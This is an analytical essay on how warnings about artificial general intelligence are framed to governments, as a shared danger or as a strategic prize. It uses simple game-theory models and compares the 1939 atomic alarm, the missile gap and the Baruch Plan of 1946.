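# Shared danger or strategic prize: how AGI risk is presented to states, and what each message invites

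## What the two framings say and how they could change a state's choice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, which might follow it, would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. Governments want to know how either would affect the balance of power, and researchers, company heads and officials give them conflicting advice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between states to build such systems first: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, or humanity may lose control of the systems. A state that fears a rival's victory has a reason to hurry, but the fear of losing control gives every state a reason to slow down.

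AGI could be both a danger to everybody and an advantage to whoever has it, so anyone who warns a government about it has to decide what to stress. Framing means stressing some aspects of an issue so that hearers judge it by them. It need not involve any falsehood, since both descriptions of AGI could be true.

Shared-threat framing presents AGI as a danger to all states, including whichever builds it first. Rendall and colleagues use it when they urge the United States to avoid "provoking a race that all humanity could lose".

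Strategic-prize framing presents AGI as a source of decisive advantage that one's own state should gain or must not lose to a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vladimir Putin had already used similar language about AI in general in 2017, when he said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described this view as commonplace in the world's capitals.

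Hybrid framing presents AGI as a danger to all and adds that one's own side must lead if it is to be handled safely. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this framing in 2026, when he wrote on X that AI safety was really at risk if any country but the United States set the world's standard. The post appears in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race story published by Transformer, an online publication about AI policy.

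### Who hears the message

A speaker may want to influence their own government, the rival government or the public. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The newspaper's other readers could see it too, including anyone at the Chinese embassy.

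Speakers can rarely address these audiences separately. A government that wants money or laws for AI has to justify them in public, and foreign ministries read one another's plans and speeches for signs of intent. Even policies that result from private briefings usually need a public justification eventually.

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that at a meeting Sacks attended, a Chinese participant said this line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how a sentence written for Americans can weaken the people abroad whom American safety advocates need.

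Messages of cooperation also reach unintended audiences. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The rival government may also value a proposal less simply because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation.

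### A worked example

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can show what a message would have to change. Suppose that two states each choose between restraint and racing. If both choose restraint, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other loses and gets −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0 on average from the contest. Racing may also end in a catastrophe, which subtracts 100 from each state's payoff. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do.

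A state that races alone can then expect 10 − 100*q*. A state that holds back while its rival races can expect −10 − 100*q*. If both race, each can expect −100*p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain while the rival races | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 5%, *p* = 10% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 20%, *p* = 25% | 0 | −10 | −30 | −25 | Stag hunt |
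| *q* = 20%, *p* = 40% | 0 | −10 | −30 | −40 | Restraint always best |

When the risks are lowest, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 0) or races (−10 instead of −15). Both therefore race and end at −10, though both would have preferred the 0 that comes with mutual restraint.

At 20% and 25%, a state is no longer tempted to race when its rival holds back, because racing loses 10 and restraint loses nothing. If the rival races, racing too still loses less than holding back (−25 instead of −30). Each side therefore does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and to race if it does not. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other.

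At 20% and 40%, restraint is the better choice in both cases: 0 against −10, and −30 against −40.

The table depends on two thresholds. If the rival holds back, racing gains a state 10 but creates a new risk *q*, so restraint is better once *q* passes 10%. If the rival races, joining in is also worth 10, because it turns a certain loss into an even contest, and it raises the risk only from *q* to *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 10 percentage points. A speaker who says that AGI is deadly no matter who builds it raises both probabilities together, which can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. To make restraint best in every case, the speaker would have to persuade a government that joining a race already under way would itself add a lot of danger, which is harder to argue.

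Published models have a similar structure. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival, exceeds *c*. When *c* is larger, both mutual caution and mutual acceleration are stable. Accelerating is always the better response to an accelerating rival, because the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial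 General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise concludes that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that unconditional restraint can be rational. It assumes that a winner who races has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, mutual restraint can hold only if leaders regard catastrophe as at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If they regard it as nearly nine times as bad, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between these two thresholds, the choice depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) places the actual contest over superintelligence in this wide range, because it argues that a race defeats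 itself.

All these games assume that somebody wins, which critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, dispute. They see no finish line in AI competition, and they argue that racing ahead often speeds up rivals, who copy the knowledge that leaks. If the critics are right, the prize is smaller than people who present AGI as a strategic prize suppose, and restraint is easier to argue for.

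### Why belief in the danger may not be enough

Roussel and colleagues point out that the risk estimates that matter are the ones leaders believe, and framing can change those beliefs. Suppose a shared-threat message fully convinces both governments of the 20% and 25% risks. They are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may still race, because each has to guess what the other will do. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. With risks of 12% and 17%, which still produce a stag hunt, that chance would have to be about 71%. Greater fear of the shared danger therefore reduces how much a government must trust its rival before holding back, but it still needs some trust.

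Suppose that only one government believes the warning. Its rival still puts the risks at 5% and 10%, and so races regardless. The convinced government can foresee this and does best by racing too, which yields −25 instead of −30, so both race. A government that believed in the 20% and 40% risks would stand aside, but its rival would then race alone. Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Roussel and colleagues model this situation. Both teams give the two states the same view of the danger and leave differing beliefs to later work. This gap is serious because warnings about AGI do not reach Washington and Beijing equally, or come from speakers whom both trust.

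Talk of the prize can undo the effect of a warning. If a government comes to value victory at 30 and defeat at −30, even risks of 20% and 40% leave it in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone now has a payoff of 10, and if the rival races, standing aside yields −50 while joining yields −40. The hybrid framing raises both the perceived danger and the perceived prize, so its effect on the hearer depends on which rises more.

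Saying that AGI is close can push a government towards either racing or restraint, depending on whether it already believes the prize outweighs the danger. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. If the prize outweighs the danger, an early arrival makes cooperation harder, because any benefits of patient development have less time to add up. An early arrival makes cooperation easier once the danger outweighs the prize.

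### Costly signals and verification

If the choice depends on trust, a state that wants restraint has to convince its rival that it will hold back. Announcements do little, because a state that plans to race would make the same ones. At risks of 5% and 10%, a state that races gets −10 if its rival also races and 5 if its rival holds back. It therefore gains 15 if an announcement persuades its rival to hold back, and making the announcement doesn't lower its payoff in either case.

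A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intent because a state with other intentions would be unlikely to accept the loss involved. Suppose a government could win its rival's confidence by shutting down a large data centre, which would reduce its own payoff by 20. The state that plans to race would refuse, since it would lose 20 to gain 15. A state that believed the risks were 20% and 25% would accept, since moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint is worth 25 to it. The rival would therefore learn something about the government's intent from the closure that it could not learn from a speech. Real governments do not know one another's payoffs so exactly, and a suspicious rival may conclude that the data centre was already obsolete.

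Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. It covers a state's later conduct, which a signal of its current intentions cannot show. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. They conclude that even countries with aligned interests will not cooperate unless they can share information and check each other's conduct. Threats to punish cheating also depend on detecting it. The 2026 LessWrong forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* goes a little further, arguing that a treaty in a stag hunt strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure that the other will cooperate, so verification and assurance are the hard part.

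AI is particularly hard to monitor. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is not easy to count, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) judges traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian uses. If states are told that the threat is shared but have no workable way to check on each other, even convinced governments are left guessing what the others are doing.

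### Can talk of a race start one?

A message can change what a government expects its rival to do, as well as how it sees the danger and the prize. In a stag hunt, that expectation alone may be enough to change the government's choice. If officials are told that the rival is already racing to build AGI, and they believe it, they will race too. The rival will see this and follow, which makes the claim true even if it was false at first.

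The worry goes back at least to 2018, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of the race narrative, as well as those of an actual race, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. These included pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They asked what AI researchers could do in response, and looked for ways to frame AI development that would encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and Transformer warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Essays from a Cambridge University project, summarised in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argue that the race framing gets its power more from this self-fulfilling effect than from its accuracy.

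The reasoning is sound for a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma both states would race whatever anyone said about the other. We also can't tell from the mechanism alone how large the effect has been. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that the rhetoric partly reflected real shifts in strategy, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals for leadership in AI. Competition between states may prompt talk of a race, and that talk may intensify the competition, so seeing the two together is not enough to separate their effects.

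The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site *Defense One* and the journal *Foreign Affairs*, for a "competition" frame. This covered arms races, Cold War comparisons, battles for talent and any other contest between states or companies. The number of articles with the frame grew, but its share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used it to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to urge a change of policy or to criticise the frame itself. Among Americans, those who used it to urge action came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

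A follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched a far larger collection and found 125,567 articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI. Competition was the most common of the four frames it studied, yet it appeared in only 1.3% of AI articles in 2020. That figure overstates talk of rivalry between states because it includes business competition, and more than a fifth of all the cases came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The frame closest to shared threat was "killer robots", whose search terms included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". It was almost as common as competition in 2015 but the rarest of the four by 2020.

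These counts show that talk of an AI arms race was less widespread than it seemed. They are a poor measure of influence, since a phrase that is rare in the news may be common in the offices where officials write budgets. They also end before the period that matters most for AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal study, says the "arms race frame" has dominated debates on AI governance since 2022, and describes officials and companies using it to resist domestic regulation.

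### Four questions for each case

Judging whether a message influenced a state means asking what the speaker said, how each audience understood it, what states then did, and what else could explain their actions. The answers often diverge. In the Shanghai episode, the White House announced a race for dominance, and at least one Chinese listener thought the announcement had weakened the advocates of guardrails. The anecdote does not show whether Beijing then dropped or delayed any safety measure. If it did, the Action Plan would be only one possible cause. The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Chinese officials had their own economic reasons for wanting AI in use quickly.

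## Two alarms about a rival's lead, in 1939 and 1957

American leaders twice heard that a rival might be ahead in developing a decisive weapon, long before anyone argued that the leader in AI would win. In 1939 the weapon was a German atomic bomb, and from 1957 it was the Soviet long-range missile. Both times the rival turned out to be well behind. Historians can now use opened archives to compare what American officials feared with what the rival was doing.

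### The letter to Roosevelt

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted the first warning, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium research might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and that a single one, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port (reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment, 2005). According to the Library of Congress (2020), he pointed out that America lacked good uranium ore, asked Roosevelt to appoint somebody to keep in touch with the physicists, and hinted at funding. He didn't ask for a bomb programme, and he mentioned only at the end that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it now held.

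Roosevelt seems to have been struck most by the end of the letter. Alexander Sachs, the economist who delivered it in October 1939, recalled the president saying its purpose was to make sure the Nazis didn't blow America up.

Washington then moved slowly. A new Uranium Committee met on 21 October and soon reported that an atomic bomb was possible. The committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history published in 1945. The first grant was $6,000, for a project that eventually cost about $2 billion. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that as late as May 1941, a National Academy of Sciences panel failed to convince Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of war research, that uranium research would produce results soon enough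 to matter in a war.

British work changed his mind. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb was practical. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that they saw no defence against a German bomb except "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", and wanted production to start even if Britain never meant to attack with it. Their memorandum led to the MAUD Committee, a group of senior British scientists. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb could be ready in about two years and that existing aircraft could carry it, and explained how to make the material for it. The head of the American committee, Lyman Briggs, locked his copy away. After weeks without a reply, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to Washington to find out why, according to the Nuclear Museum.

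Atomic Archive credits the MAUD report with turning the American effort around. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium work until the war ended. By September he was saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (Nuclear Museum, 2014). Bush sent Roosevelt the Academy's final report on 27 November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later, and Roosevelt replied in January.

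Officials had therefore known about the German danger for two years before they spent serious money in response. They began spending it once credible scientists had told them that a bomb could be ready during the war, and once the United States had entered the war or was about to. The letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests, since Frisch and Peierls reached their conclusion without it and Washington would have heard from the British anyway. But Frisch and Peierls were also afraid of a German bomb, so the fear of losing to Hitler still had a large effect.

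### After the German threat faded

In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German physicists continued their reactor experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Federation of American Scientists attributes this partly to a quiet agreement among the physicists to play down the possibility of a bomb. Many historians doubt this and instead blame scientific misjudgements and a lack of resources. The Federation also says that the British learned of the German failure in the summer of 1943, but that the Americans did not accept the little that British scientists told them.

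The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American project at Los Alamos to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Groves similarly testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge. Late in 1944 Rotblat concluded that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

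Hardly anyone followed Rotblat in leaving. The reason he heard most often for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how their work would be used. The historian Alex Wellerstein warns in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* that the popular story of Rotblat's departure is too simple. Rotblat first told it publicly in 1985. By his own account, security officers had suspected him of planning to take secrets to the Soviets, and he agreed to say that he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland.

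By then the project employed more than 100,000 people and had another enemy as its target, so the end of the German threat did not stop it. Soviet spies were already reporting on it to Moscow, which had begun its own programme. Einstein had warned of a race with Germany, but the lasting race was with the Soviet Union, which he hadn't mentioned. The Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control failed to prevent that race.

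### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008* (Kristensen and Norris, 2009) describes near panic in the United States. The Soviet Union made the panic worse three days after the launch by announcing a new thermonuclear warhead.

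President Dwight Eisenhower had already asked a panel of outside experts, the Gaither committee, to study civil defence. Its secret report in November went well beyond that subject, warning that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It proposed raising the planned American force from 80 ICBMs to 600. The extra spending, including fallout shelters, would come to about $44 billion over five years. Eisenhower accepted only some of the proposals, but the gist of the report soon reached the newspapers.

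In December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had cut the figure for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200. The table compares the later forecast with the actual Soviet force, using figures from Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA records and essays. The American numbers come from Gartner in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

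| Year | Agencies' forecast of Soviet ICBMs, mid-year | US Air Force's forecast, mid-year | Actual Soviet launchers, mid-year | American ICBMs, end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 13 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 60 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 213 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 627 |

Gartner's series seems to count warheads, so it slightly overstates the number of missiles. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists deployments that imply about 57 missiles at the end of 1961. The gap favoured the United States even allowing for the half-year difference between the columns, since it had about 13 ICBMs at the end of 1960 and the Soviet Union had four six months later.

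Better information had made the forecast less alarming, but the administration's critics publicly treated the change as a reason for suspicion. In 1959 the defence secretary had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. When his successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap, Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing to ask why the "yardstick" had changed.

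John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that year and won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) lists the gap among the influences on the result. Almost any issue could have decided an election that close, so we can't tell from the vote how much the gap mattered. It is also unclear whether Kennedy knew the claim was wrong. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the story that officials kept him uninformed until he took office, but notes that conclusive evidence arrived only in late 1961.

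The evidence came mainly from satellites. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite brought back more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, called the gap a hoax. Even so, State Department records show that in mid-1961 the agencies' estimates of the current Soviet force still ranged from "a few" to 125. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the State Department.

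### How much of the build-up the alarm caused

Soviet leaders did much to create the alarm. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. He wanted the prestige of a large missile force he did not have, and his claim gave Americans who wanted a larger force of their own their best evidence.

The American armed services also had a stake in their forecasts. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, usually gave the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But in February 1960 even the Army and Navy expected about 140 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, 35 times the real number. Rivalry over budgets can explain why the services disagreed, but not why they all overestimated by so much.

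Much of the shared error came from real uncertainty. The U-2 had photographed only part of the country, and analysts reasoned that it might have missed some missiles. British analysts had much the same intelligence but forecast more accurately because they started from different assumptions, so the evidence did not make the American conclusion inevitable. In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an agency official argues that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis but "did not cause it", and blames Soviet successes and public comparisons of the two forces. The agency had an interest in making that argument, but the secret estimates were less alarming than the speeches. In February 1960 their writers saw "no indication" of a Soviet crash programme, according to the text in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

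The United States would have built ICBMs without Sputnik, since Eisenhower had given the Atlas missile top priority in 1955. The alarm made the work faster and broader. Bird and Bird find that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Kennedy accelerated the programme again in early 1961, before the agencies corrected their estimate.

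The correction did not reverse any of this. In *Defense: 200 on Target*, TIME reported 200 American ICBMs ready for use, at least twice the estimated Soviet force, and a longer-term aim of more than 1,000. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that planners had prepared for what the Soviets could build because they couldn't be sure what the Soviets intended to build. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information, and he thought the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. McNamara had reasons to present his own decisions as prudent, but this admission made them look worse. Fear of a rival's lead probably explains much of the speed of the American build-up and some of its size. Military interests and worst-case planning kept it going after that fear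 had proved false.

The alarm also damaged diplomacy. Eisenhower had suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly in the hope of arms control, but resumed them under pressure to find out how many missiles the Soviets had. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. Two weeks later, a summit in Paris where the leaders had planned to discuss a nuclear test ban collapsed. Nobody knows whether the summit would have produced a treaty, but the search for missiles that did not exist helped cause its collapse.

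### When such a warning is justified

In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. Preparing for an unlikely threat is worthwhile if the threat is serious enough. Anyone who thought a Nazi monopoly on the bomb 100 times as bad as a wasted programme should have acted if the chance of German success was above 1%. Hitler would probably never have accepted inspectors, so Einstein's warning did not spoil a chance of mutual restraint.

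By the same reasoning, one should redo the calculation when *p* falls, which is roughly what Rotblat did in 1944. *C* should also include the danger from any programmes that one's own effort provokes elsewhere, which few people counted in 1939.

The case for the missile-gap alarm is weaker. The United States had nearly 7,000 nuclear weapons for its bombers in 1960, by Gartner's count. The worry was that a surprise attack might destroy the bombers before they could be used. Yet the February 1960 estimate concluded that even with 400 to 500 missiles, the Soviet Union would face retaliation from bombers in the air, surviving missiles and ships at sea. There were good reasons to protect the bombers and to look harder for Soviet missiles, but much weaker reasons to tell voters that the Soviets were ahead.

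### Whether strength brings agreement

Defenders of such warnings also argue that rivals bargain only with the strong. McNamara told senators in 1963 that the treaty banning most nuclear tests was "a product of Western strength", according to TIME's *Defense: The Atomic Arsenal*. But he was seeking votes from senators who feared the treaty would weaken the country, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both the United States and the Soviet Union another reason to want it.

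NATO's decision of December 1979 is a better test, because the allies announced in advance what they wanted in return for restraint. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO agreed to station 572 American missiles there from 1983, and at the same time offered talks to limit such weapons on both sides. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed cancelling the deployment if the Soviets scrapped their own such missiles. They refused, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. They returned in 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side sent inspectors to monitor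 the other.

This supports the claim. The final terms were close to those Moscow had rejected in 1981, and without missiles in Europe the United States would have had little to trade for the SS-20s. But strength alone doesn't explain the timing. The deployment first led to a Soviet walkout from the talks and one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. The agreement came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, wanting to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's planned missile defences. A different Soviet leader facing the same missiles might have kept refusing.

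The allies had also paired their threat with an offer to remove the American missiles if Moscow gave up its own. The Americans who warned of a missile gap made no such offer, and Khrushchev could hardly have accepted one, because he did not have the missiles to give up.

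## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and Soviet suspicion

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. Bernard Baruch, who presented the offer to the United Nations, described the bomb as a danger to every nation. Soviet officials called his plan a way to keep the American monopoly, and by the end of the year it had failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who look to this history for guidance on AI tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure. Those lessons depend on whether the plan failed because of its warning or because of the terms attached to it.

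### The scientists' campaign

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb believed that other countries could soon make one and that no defence would work against it. After the war they formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. Its first book, *One World or None*, came out in early 1946 with essays by Einstein, Niels Bohr and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. The book cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). One essay described what a single small atomic bomb would do to New York. Einstein's essay called for a supranational organisation that could make it impossible for any country to wage war.

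The campaigners used fear deliberately. In January 1946 the Nobel-winning chemist Harold Urey began an article in *Collier's* magazine with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science. The campaigners hoped frightened voters would demand international control, and their articles and broadcasts usually ended by calling for it. Psychologists have since studied this combination of threat and remedy in other fear appeals.

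Bohr disliked this approach and wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve. The Spectator (1946) wrote in June that the first shock was wearing off and that solid information would now do more good than "the monotonous repetition of emotive noises".

Eugene Rabinowitch, who had taken part in the campaign, came to think it had backfired. In January 1951 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Americans had learned how terrible the bomb was, but not that negotiation offered the best escape from it. He concluded that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". A year earlier, most of the public had backed Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

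The campaign is probably only partly to blame for that. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites surveys from September 1945, when the campaign had barely begun. About 70% of Americans already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% doubted the country could keep it for long. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, gave Americans a new reason to want more powerful weapons.

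Fear of the bomb helped change official policy for a time. Zaidi and Dafoe find that domestic pressure made Truman endorse international control in late 1945, before his secretary of state had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. They also credit the scientists' prestige and wider alarm about atomic war with getting serious consideration for a scheme that would normally have looked naive.

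### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to study how international control might work. David Lilienthal, who had led the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the committee's five consultants, and Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

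The consultants thought that inspectors could not keep the peace if governments kept running their own uranium mines and plants that could make bomb-grade material. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. Under the proposal, the Authority would own all the mines and run all the dangerous plants, so anyone else who ran one would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

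Governments could still have power stations. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. It would also spread its own plants among many countries, so no single state would hold them all if the system broke down.

The consultants left out penalties because they did not want terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to *International Control*, a history from the US energy department's information office.

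Even this version required more of Moscow than of Washington at the start. Each country would reveal its facilities and hand them over in stages, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end, and the report set no date for ending American bomb production. The consultants were cautious because almost anything the United States disclosed could speed up a rival's bomb programme.

### What Baruch changed

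Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch kept most of the report's scheme but made it tougher. He began his speech of 14 June by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and he warned that war would harm "victor, vanquished, and neutrals alike" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

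Baruch presented the bomb as a shared threat, but he also called it a "winning weapon" and said that a country would need more than words before it gave one up.

Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to block such punishment. He argued that there would be little time for debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

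Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining know-how only when the whole system was working. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says more bluntly that the United States would give up its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then abandon the process with little to lose.

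Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Wallace thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Acheson made a similar objection. Baruch could probably have given way on the veto without losing much, but he had told Americans so often that the issue was vital that he had little room to compromise.

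### The Soviet reply

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate replied with a plan that put disarmament before control, the reverse of Baruch's order. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed an immediate ban on atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the United Nations would develop a system of control afterwards.

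| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Punishment for violations | Not specified | Fixed in advance | Under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Does not cover punishment | Stays in force |
| When American bombs go | At the end | Once control is working | Within three months |

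Gromyko soon softened the point about punishment. At the end of July he told a closed meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions too, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But he also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

The Soviets had several grounds for suspicion. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the process. Inspectors might find Soviet atomic plants and help an enemy bomb them. The United States and its allies also dominated the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would really be American.

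In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly that Baruch's plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly. Gromyko repeated the charge at the UN Security Council the following February (*Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He called the American proposals "one-sided" and said that some people were using continued bomb production to pressure other nations.

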